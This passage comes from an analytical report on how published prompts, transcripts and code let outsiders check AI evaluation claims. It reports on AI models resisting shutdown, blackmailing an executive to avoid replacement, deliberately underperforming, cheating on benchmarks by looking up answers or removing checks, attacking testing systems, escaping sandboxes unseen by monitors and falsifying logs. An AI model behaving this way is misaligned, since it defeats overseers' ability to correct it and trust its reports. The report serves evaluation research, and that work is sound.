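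Another critic doubted that the original instructions were ambiguous, arguing that if someone taking a math quiz had agreed to let go of the pen when asked, hiding it would be strange. A Google DeepMind researcher thought an escape room was a better comparison, because the problems were trivial and the shutdown notice was dramatic. In 89% of the noncompliant runs in which the prompt had told Gemini to allow shutdown, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was the real puzzle.

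The experiments can't show which of these views is right. A model that avoids shutdown only to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done, so the critics' explanation also predicts full compliance in the last row of the table. Palisade's later title, which attributes the behavior to incomplete tasks, is close to Google DeepMind's account of what triggers it. The two sides now disagree mainly about how much that trigger matters.

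Unclear priorities are also a weaker explanation for Grok 4's behavior, because it usually resisted shutdown even when Palisade's prompt told it to put shutdown ahead of the task. Google DeepMind did not test that model. Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm. Thorstad is right about the task, and this limits what the study can show about catastrophic risk. But Grok 4 was not the only model that resisted despite explicit instructions. Palisade's 23.4% resistance rate for o4-mini also came from runs with an instruction to allow shutdown before the task was complete.

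### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

Palisade's critics mostly disputed a few sentences of instructions, but in a more elaborate test, critics can dispute the whole scenario. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in fictional companies and released the code. In the best-known scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both blackmailed him in 96% of runs when they also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. No model blackmailed him when there was neither a goal conflict nor a threat of replacement.

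Anthropic acknowledged designing the scenario to make blackmail look like the only option. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the rest of the board was unreachable, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The 96% blackmail rate therefore comes from a scenario chosen because it produced failures, and can't be used to estimate how often models would blackmail people in real offices.

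Because the prompts are public, outsiders can judge how artificial the scenarios are. The programmer Simon Willison went through the code and quoted part of a more extreme scenario in a blog post about *Agentic Misalignment*. In it, an executive is trapped in an overheating server room, and the model receives an alert that lists the oxygen level, the time he has left and the code for cancelling the emergency call. Anthropic acknowledged that putting so many important facts together might have encouraged the models to use them all, as in a story where every detail must matter.

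Readers also noticed a line in the system prompt that asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a test suggesting that this line caused the self-preservation, and one researcher's reply that the behavior persisted without it. Experiments by another blogger, nostalgebraist, suggest that both claims could be right. Nostalgebraist rewrote the scenario as an ordinary change of software supplier with more professional characters. Claude Opus 4 then blackmailed someone in 1 of 30 runs, but tried to undermine the change in about half. Without the line, ten runs of one rewritten version contained no self-preservation, but the original scenario still produced blackmail.

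Nostalgebraist had dismissed Anthropic's study as unserious but found the results of the more realistic version more alarming. The published prompts made it possible to test the objection. Thezvi argues that a model shouldn't blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic story, which is a fair defense of the study as proof that the behavior can occur. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the purpose was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". One vivid example can do that, but policymakers also need to know how likely the behavior is, and they can't learn that from this scenario.

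The 2026 update raises similar questions. In one scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Lynch and colleagues told the assistant to "do the right thing, even when it's hard" and gave it a history in which raising concerns had worked. The instruction and the history may have encouraged it to go further. The story's details clearly affected the results. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked confidential information more often in earlier versions of the scenario, which had a more active human go-between, but never did so itself in 20 runs of the final version.

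### Test awareness

An unrealistic scenario is a bigger problem if the model recognizes that it may be in an evaluation, which is called test awareness. A model with test awareness can't necessarily tell tests from real use, because it may suspect a test in both.

Using real targets doesn't always stop a model from suspecting a simulation. In July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a UK AISI evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is a simulation.

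A model can also recognize a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Searching a model's answers for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

Recognizing an evaluation matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was in an evaluation. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached. Experiments that change the prompt are better evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to the prompt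 describing the task as part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted results substantially in opposite directions. Test awareness can therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is, so a reader can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

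Developers don't always report how much test awareness changes a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that 43% of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed internal signs that test awareness had influenced a choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change. If it published the audit prompts, outsiders could look for obvious signs of a test, such as implausibly convenient emails, and ask other models whether the situation seems real. They could also remove those signs and check whether any model they can query behaves differently.

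### The costs of publishing prompts

Developers collect training data largely from the web, so published prompts can end up in the training data of later models. A model that has seen a test may recognize it or have learned the expected response, so its score no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar situations. This contamination can also make a model look worse. Discussions of shutdown tests often describe AI systems resisting shutdown, which a model could learn to imitate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that companies don't adequately disclose how much their tests overlap with their training data, so outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly.

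A developer can also deliberately tune a model to a public test. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a low score on a famous scenario could mean that the model has learned either not to blackmail people or to recognize this story. In an experiment cited by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario was 0%, but rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test awareness. The 0% was therefore partly a result of recognizing a test, though the experiment doesn't show whether the model had seen this one in training.

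Some prompts and rubrics are dangerous to publish. A rubric for grading answers about biological weapons, for example, may have to contain the correct answers. Developers can show such material to reviewers in confidence. The danger does not justify withholding everything, since Palisade's math problems and Anthropic's office emails would not help anyone build a weapon.

Releasing a few sample items avoids most of the problems with releasing them all. A sample shows the format and difficulty of the questions, but the developer can choose flattering ones, and a handful can't reveal gaps in coverage. It would be better to release a random sample and a count of all the items by topic and language. Developers can often publish the full rubric even when they must withhold the prompts.

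A held-out set gives more protection against contamination and tuning. The test's creators divide the items at random, publish half and keep the rest private. If a model refuses 99% of the public requests but only 90% of the private ones, it has probably learned something specific to the public half. Outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private half, although the holder can publish a digital fingerprint of the file in advance and release the items later to prove that nobody changed them. The private items also become less secret with use, because testing a model on its developer's servers gives the developer access to every request.

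Lynch and colleagues used some models to develop their scenarios, which biases comparisons in favor of the others. They want researchers to build fixed, shared versions to remove this bias, but fixed public scenarios are also the easiest kind to train on. Testers could keep the rubric fixed and write new stories for each round, although this would make scores from different years harder to compare. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a broader approach that combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures.

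### Verdicts without the model's answers

The table assumes that the developer has published the score, the complete prompts and the rubric, but no transcripts.

| Type of claim | What the prompts and rubric add | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A recipe for trying to produce the behavior again | A genuine transcript, from the original test or a new run |
| Rate | Whether the requests and the definition of failure match the claim | The answers, and the judge's error rates |
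| Comparison | Whether both systems faced the same questions and rules, and a way to test other models | The answers, and evidence of equal elicitation |
| Causal | Rival explanations, and the text needed to test them by changing one thing at a time | Results from those tests |
| Absence | Gaps in coverage that weaken the claim, and clues that might reveal the test to the model | Tests that fill the gaps, though even these cannot prove absence |
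| Adequacy | Whether the test fits the threat model | A threshold, the results, and evidence about safeguards in real use |

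## What transcripts support

Transcripts show the model's replies, which a reader can't get from the prompts and rubric. For an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, they also show the commands it ran and the results. How much an outsider can conclude from them depends largely on how they were selected for release.

### Excerpts, random samples and complete sets

A few transcripts can show that a model has done something, but not how often it does it. Suppose a researcher publishes five transcripts in which a model deletes a user's files without permission. If the researcher ran the test five times, the model did this every time. If there were 10,000 runs and these were the only bad ones, the rate was 0.05%. The five transcripts would look the same in both cases. Likewise, five reassuring transcripts from a developer don't show how often the model behaves well.

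Publishing only part of a transcript can also mislead. A reader who saw Claude Opus 4's blackmail email but not the system prompt's line about pursuing its goals would miss one of the main points in dispute. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a full log into inputs (everything the agent received before it started), execution (its reasoning, actions and their results) and outputs (its final answer and the grading). They want the log to include the grader's rubric and decision because the grader, rather than the agent, may have made the mistake.

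A random sample of transcripts can support an estimate of how often something happens, with a margin of error. The sample should come from the runs that matter to the claim, such as the passes if someone suspects that cheating inflated a score, or the failures if they doubt that a low score reflects a lack of ability. To show that the sample is random, the developer can number all the runs, publish a digital fingerprint of each transcript, and only then let an outsider pick the numbers, so that the developer can't swap an embarrassing transcript for a better one.

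A large sample of transcripts may support one claim but not another. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that in 1.9% of the real coding sessions it examined, an agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. But the sessions for each model came from a different, non-random part of the data, so the researchers warn against using the results to compare models.

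A complete set of transcripts, like patient-level data in medicine, lets readers recount the results in full. Multiplying the numbers of models, tasks and attempts helps to check that no transcripts are missing. For example, a UK AISI study of nine models on 71 tasks, with ten attempts at each, should have 6,390 transcripts, and it does. This check would reveal a few missing runs, but not an entire batch that the tester ran earlier and discarded.

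Developers have reasons to withhold transcripts, including users' privacy, trade secrets and the risk that later models will train on the answers. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators restricted access. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks when the rest must stay secret.

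### Correcting a score from a sample

Suppose an agent passes 60% of its tasks, and an outsider reads the transcripts of 50 randomly chosen passes. In six of them, the agent found the answer online instead of solving the problem. The estimated share of cheats among all the passes is then 12%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%.

If cheats count as failures, the corrected score is 60% × (1 − 0.12), or about 53%. The two ends of the interval give a range of about 46% to 57%. Reading 200 passes and finding the same share of cheats would narrow the range to about 50% to 55%. If the outsider found no cheats among the 50, the rule of three would still allow up to 6% of the passes to be cheats, and the corrected score could be as low as 56%.

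The range covers only the uncertainty from reading 50 passes instead of all of them. It leaves out chance variation in the original 60% and any cheats the reader missed. If the reader catches three in four cheats, the sample would contain about eight cheats instead of the six found, and the corrected score would fall to about 50%. The score also depends on the rule for counting cheating runs, as it did for METR's time horizons. Based on the six cheats found, excluding cheating runs instead of counting them as failures would give about 57%.

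### The case that scores need logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent's score until someone has read the logs. People who rely on a score usually make three inferences from it, and each can be wrong in a way the score doesn't show.

Whether a score reflects an agent's ability is a question of internal validity. A score is too high if the agent copied the answer, and too low if the test environment lacked a tool the agent needed. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing missing software packages.

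External validity concerns whether ability on a test translates into usefulness outside it. A METR study found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs. The agent had met the test's requirements, but these didn't cover everything the maintainers wanted.

A capable agent may still be unsafe to use. Kirgis and colleagues treat this as a separate threat, one that affects safety evaluation. An agent that fails because of a typing error and one that fails by deleting a branch of the project both score zero. An agent can also behave dangerously on the way to a correct answer.

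Their case study uses the airline part of τ-Bench, in which an agent plays a customer service worker. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. Using results for 13 models, the researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which better agents did worse than weaker ones. Two AI models then read the logs to judge whether the grading had been fair, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

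A review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The usual score for this test is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five tries. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Nearly all of this increase comes from dividing by fewer tasks. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is about 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 is 10, so the agents had been reliably completing about ten sound tasks and almost no faulty ones. The AI readers also followed a rubric that excluded any run that had passed, so they could find faults that had lowered the scores but not faults that had raised them. Still, a team at Amazon had separately checked the tasks by hand and flagged 20 of the same 25, and Kirgis and colleagues released their transcripts,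 so others can examine the disputed cases.

The logs also showed a difference between two models with roughly equal scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo broke it about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen tasks is a small number, but an airline choosing between the two models would want to know this.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that log reading would still be necessary with better tests, because designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. They also argue that it matters how an agent succeeded, because a test is supposed to predict how the agent will do elsewhere, and one that copied an answer may have nothing to copy next time. Both arguments are convincing for agents but much weaker for multiple-choice tests, where the log may contain little beyond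 the question and the letter the model chose. An outsider without the developer's logs can also rerun the test, but the new logs would need reading too.

### Cheating in agent logs

CAISI has done the most systematic government search for past cheating. It searched logs that it had collected for other purposes, as Hamin and Edelman (2025) describe in *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations*. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the method. Three AI models read each log along with the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each model rated its confidence in any cheating it found from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases where the average confidence was at least 5. People then checked every reported case in which cheating had succeeded.

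| Test | What the agent should do | What it did instead | Logs with a successful cheat (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a secret string by solving a hacking puzzle | Looked up the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Read a later version of the code, in which someone had already fixed it | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real bug | Removed checks or added special code to pass the tests | 0.2% |
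| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Exploit a particular security flaw | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to change a score much, but averaging hides differences between models. All five cases of removed checks or special code came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which tried 498 tasks, so its rate was about 1%. On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks, several models found the same few loopholes.

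Failed attempts to cheat were far more common than successful ones. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret string at least once, and no guess worked. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, so Kirgis and colleagues advise counting cheats separately for passed and failed runs. But they matter for claims about how a model behaves, since a model that tries to cheat and fails might succeed elsewhere.

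Whether an agent broke a rule also depends on its instructions. CAISI found that it had never told the models not to look up Cybench answers online. The logs were enough to show that passes obtained this way didn't measure hacking skill, but not that the models had disobeyed instructions.

UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks a task's rules or falls outside the task's scope. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, it used an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions in its cybersecurity tests. Every model attempted to cheat in some runs. Some searched for solutions online, and others attacked systems that were not part of the task, including the one they were running on. In one test that a setup error had made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set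 off a security alert but did no damage.

The institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, using a different design, had found that more capable models generally cheated more, according to NIST, of which CAISI is part. They rewrote common tests so that no honest solution existed and any pass had to be a cheat. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. The results may differ because an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to cheat, so neither study's rate should be applied to ordinary tasks.

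UK AISI says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated them. That is a reasonable assurance from a careful tester, but readers can't check it without the transcripts.

### What outsiders found in public logs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere, lets outsiders do such checks. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine tests, at a cost of about $40,000, and released all the logs. They used an AI reader to help search 2,184 transcripts from four of the tests. In eight cases on a web research test, an agent had found the official answers online. Some agents in the airline test would have charged the wrong credit card.

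The search also exposed a mistake in the airline test's official scaffold, which gave each agent a few worked examples, some of them actual test questions. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they discarded the results, which they had seen no reason to do from the scores alone.

Because the release was complete, others could search the parts that Kapoor and colleagues had not. The DebugML research group later found leaked answers in the logs for USACO, a programming test outside the original search. In DebugML's 2026 audit of public logs, one leaderboard entry fell from first place to fourteenth. A few excerpts from its successful runs would probably have looked like good work.

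Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, now requires a log for every passing run. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* separates cheating by entrants from shortcuts taken by the agent itself. One company had hidden encrypted solutions in its agent's program. Another, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's test files along with its agent, which it called an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both entries. In several runs, an agent called ForgeCode had downloaded the solution and saved it in its own notes file, and Terminal-Bench set those runs' scores to zero. It plans to have an AI judge read every passing run and to release the judge's code so that entrants can check their own runs first.

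Public transcripts can also show that two results aren't comparable. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents were online. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify which setup was correct.

### Low scores that conceal refusals

Reading transcripts matters just as much when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The 6,390 transcripts mentioned earlier come from AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations by Analysing Transcripts* (2025), which covers nine unnamed models' attempts at hacking puzzles. The models came from two developers, and the newest model from each solved 55% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts.

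The researchers read some failed runs on ten tasks and noticed that one model, which they call B4, often refused to take part. They then measured the length of every transcript. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 had typically sent its refusal through the tool for submitting answers, been told the answer was wrong, and refused again. It used this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

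B4's score therefore did not measure its hacking ability. The institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. An attacker who found a way around the refusals might get much better results. Other models gave up by asking the user for help or declaring the task impossible. These cases are harder to find because no single phrase identifies them.

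The researchers got the idea from reading a small sample, and they needed a simple count across the complete set to learn how common the problem was.

### How far to trust an automated reader

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so most of these studies used AI models to read them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding one kind of behavior in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, so a model that does the task poorly can still be good at reading the logs. Their results only partly support this.

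| Reader | Tasks flagged as faulty (of 50) | Flags that matched the researchers' manual check | Faulty tasks missed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 (73%) | 1 |
| Amazon team (people) | 24 | 20 (83%) | 5 |

The AI readers missed very little but raised many false alarms. Someone who relied on GPT-5 alone would have concluded that 70% of the tasks were faulty, instead of 50%. Readers like these are useful for choosing which transcripts a person should read, but much less useful for estimating how many tasks are faulty. The table treats the researchers' manual check as correct, although the Amazon team disagreed with it on nine of the 50 tasks.

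Other studies measured only one kind of error. Kapoor and colleagues checked between 31 and 49 flagged runs on each of three tests and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They didn't estimate how many cases the AI reader had missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts it had not flagged. They also checked only flags for ignoring instructions and for verifying answers, not flags for cheating. UK AISI tested its monitor on known examples of cheating but, like CAISI, still treats its rates as lower bounds.

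For an existence claim, false alarms do little harm because a person can check each flagged case. Missed cases matter more when a developer says its monitoring found nothing, and even testing the monitoring on known cases won't show whether it catches forms of cheating nobody has thought of.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. People often quote this reasoning to explain why a model misbehaved, and it can be good evidence. In a test cited by Kirgis and colleagues, o3 reasoned that a high score on physics questions would be penalized, and wrote that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". If a model writes down such a plan and then carries it out, deliberate underperformance explains its wrong answers better than a lack of knowledge does. In another run, o3 answered honestly, and only its reasoning showed that it had considered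 underperforming.

Silence in a transcript is much weaker evidence. In UK AISI's cheating study, models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, seldom wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. Asking the models afterwards did not settle whether they had knowingly cheated. They didn't always admit to what they had done, and called it wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model raised in writing whether an action would be cheating, then took that action.

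Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reader who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have missed that increase. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. To interpret a log, a reader therefore needs to know whether the developer trained on the reasoning, and the log doesn't contain that information.

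Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarizes results the institute published in December, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the changes came faster than they had expected. A Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about six.

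Recent models were also better at leaving a specified subject out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The testers had told them to do this, so the result is evidence of an ability, not of how often models do it unprompted.

Reading only the actions has limits too. In another of the institute's tests, models had to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the 45% excludes those runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Someone reading logs afterward has more time than a live monitor, but may miss the same actions if they look like ordinary work.

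Outsiders often see less of a model's reasoning than its developer does. Some companies hide the reasoning or publish only a summary, which may omit a crucial sentence. Even UK AISI had to exclude GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access.

A transcript may also be false. The logs from an AI agent's 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face included falsified entries. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that evaluators should treat everything a possibly hostile agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record it. Rein still considers current models fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning.

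As with the shutdown tests, changing one thing at a time is usually a better way to find a cause than reading a model's reasoning. The testing company Scale AI saw in the logs that models were looking up answers on Hugging Face, which hosts many public tests, and suspected that this was raising their scores. When it blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%, which showed how much the lookups mattered.

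### Verdicts for excerpts and fuller releases

These verdicts apply to genuine transcripts from the system named in the claim.

| Type of claim | Selected excerpts | Random sample or complete set | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can confirm it, if they include the full instructions and context | Can reveal cases that the developer missed | Evidence that the log is genuine |
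| Rate | No support | An estimate with a margin of error from a sample, or a full recount from a complete set | The error rates of whoever reads the logs, and evidence that no runs are missing |
| Comparison | No support | A check that both systems had the same tools, rules and number of attempts | Equal elicitation, and a reader that is equally accurate on both |
| Causal | A possible explanation, especially if the model wrote down a plan and followed it | Patterns that fit or conflict with the explanation | An experiment that changes one thing at a time |
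| Absence | Can refute it with one counterexample, but never confirm it | Can show whether the model really tried, and limit how often the behavior occurred in this test | Tests under other conditions, and a reader that catches hidden cases |
| Adequacy | Can expose a safeguard that failed | Better estimates of how often safeguards fail and how serious the failures are | A threshold, a threat model, and evidence from real use |

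## What code and test environments support

Evaluation code shows the rules for every run of a test, including which tools the model had, how long it could work, how many attempts it got, and how the grader decided whether an answer passed. A transcript shows only what happened in one run. The test environment consists of the files, programs and simulated machines the model works with. An outsider who has the code and the environment, and can query the model, can rerun the test and change any part of it.

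Some rules appear only in the code, like the hidden function in New York's Forensic Statistical Tool. A less serious example comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Its creators ran each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from those results. Sayash Kapoor's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) explains that when the three results were identical, the grader rejected correct answers because of tiny rounding differences. A written rubric that allowed for "normal variation" would not have revealed this problem.

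### Recomputing, rerunning and repeating

People use the word "reproduce" to mean recomputing a result from the original runs, rerunning the developer's code, or repeating a test independently by writing new code from a description of the original.

Recomputing can reveal errors in the analysis. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the time horizon and β is the curve's steepness. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitting program mistakenly penalized steep curves. This made the estimated time horizons of the strongest models too long, because the test has few tasks long enough to show where their success rates drop. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 cut recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, without any new runs.

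Outsiders can do this kind of check too, because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. But they can't rerun the whole test, since only 34 of its 228 tasks are public. When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects that the model is just very good at a few of them, but the recalculation couldn't establish the cause.

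Regrading old answers and generating new ones can give quite different results. In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) tested a program that checks whether a model's answer follows the user's instructions and tries to repair it if not. With the smallest model, the program increased the number of fully compliant answers by 88 out of 329. Regrading the same answers with a corrected grader reduced the gain to 66. Yuan then fixed a related problem in the program and generated new answers, and the gain rose to 92. Comparing only the first and last figures could hide how much the grading errors mattered.

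The shutdown-resistance experiments show the difference between rerunning the original code and rebuilding the experiment. The BlueDot participant reran Palisade's code, which kept the scoring the same but would also have carried over any mistakes in it. Google DeepMind built its own version and avoided that problem, but its stricter scoring made some of its results hard to compare with Palisade's.

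The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) uses badges to show what others have checked about a paper. The descriptions below come from sysartifacts' *Badges* and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put their artifacts in a public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artifacts are documented, consistent and complete, and they run |
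| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the results with artifacts it developed independently |

ACM swapped the meanings of its "reproduced" and "replicated" badges in 2020, so readers need to check the date of an older badge. None of the badges shows that a paper's conclusion is right. For example, if a grader rejects correct answers, even a careful rerun will reproduce the wrong score.

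### Google's rerun of Meta's cyber tests

In 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a group of security tests for language models. In some of them, a model had to find and exploit flaws in small programs written for the test. On one set, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, scored 5%. Meta concluded that models at the time needed to improve a lot on these tests and were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defense.

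Researchers at Project Zero, Google's security research team, thought the setup was unrealistically difficult. A model had to read a program and reply immediately in a fixed format. It couldn't write out its reasoning or try an answer and revise it, as a human researcher would. Glazunov and Brand (2024) first ran the tests with Meta's prompt to see whether they got similar scores. They then let the models reason in writing, gave them tools to examine and run the programs, and allowed up to 16 steps per attempt. Their software checked whether each answer worked.

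| Setup for GPT-4 Turbo | One attempt | Ten attempts | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's setup, Meta's result | 5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta's setup, Google's rerun | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Google's setup | 71% | 100% | 100% |

The rise from 5% to 100% came partly from giving the model more attempts, but mostly from letting it reason and use tools. Twenty attempts with Meta's setup reached only 20%, while a single attempt with Google's, which allowed both, reached 71%.

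On another set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76%. Part of the increase came from detecting success more reliably, which doubled the score to 32% even with Meta's prompt. Glazunov and Brand also noticed that some of the problems had an easy solution that the designers had not intended. When they removed it and ran the tests again, the score fell from 76% to 55%. Readers could not have learned from Meta's scores alone that the models were capable of more or that the tests were flawed.

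Even the improved setup understated what at least one model could do. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on the first set with twenty attempts, but up to 72% after the researchers added one sentence that stated the goal more clearly. So even when an outsider gets a higher score, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Why the rerun did not show that the models were dangerous

Meta's argument depended on the assumption that a model with dangerous hacking skills would do well on its tests. Google's rerun showed that this assumption was unreliable, because a model could do badly with Meta's setup and still solve every problem in the first set with a better one. The low scores were therefore no longer good evidence that models lacked dangerous skills.

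That left Meta's conclusion unsupported, but not necessarily false. Showing that the models were dangerous would also have required evidence that the ability to pass these tests was enough to cause serious harm. Glazunov and Brand thought it was not. Every test program contained a flaw, and the model always knew how to send input to it, whereas security researchers often spend much of their time working out where to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand concluded that models still needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to researchers' daily work. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* similarly argues that the model was not dangerous but that Meta's reasoning was wrong.

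Meta's numbers were fairly reproducible. Google's rerun with the original setup gave 2% instead of 5% on the first set, and the same 16% on the second. If Google had stopped there, it would have confirmed the scores and missed the problem. When a paper claims a model lacks a capability, released code is valuable mainly because outsiders can try to make the model do better.

### Faults in graders and scaffolds

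A faulty grader can also hide a model's ability. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks used by METR, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. They also cite a 17% error for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which they attribute to overly strict ranges for numerical answers.

Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 78% to 95% after the benchmark's creators checked its answers by hand. The grader had rejected answers over tiny rounding differences and had marked valid answers wrong when a task could be interpreted in more than one way. The creators also removed a task that had become impossible because the link to its data was broken.

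The test's developers had not noticed these problems at first because the best agents then scored only about 20%. A grader can't wrongly reject a correct answer until some model gives one. This is a particular concern in tests for dangerous abilities, because the grader may first fail when a model first acquires the ability.

Grading errors can also make scores too high. Kapoor mentions that τ-Bench, the customer service test, once counted empty responses as successes. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and updated another 53. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains that most of these tasks had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on or had scoring errors.

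The choice of scaffold made an even bigger difference on CORE-Bench. Kapoor's team originally tested every model with CORE-Agent, a scaffold the team had built. Nicholas Carlini then tried Opus 4.5 with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scores below predate the grading corrections.

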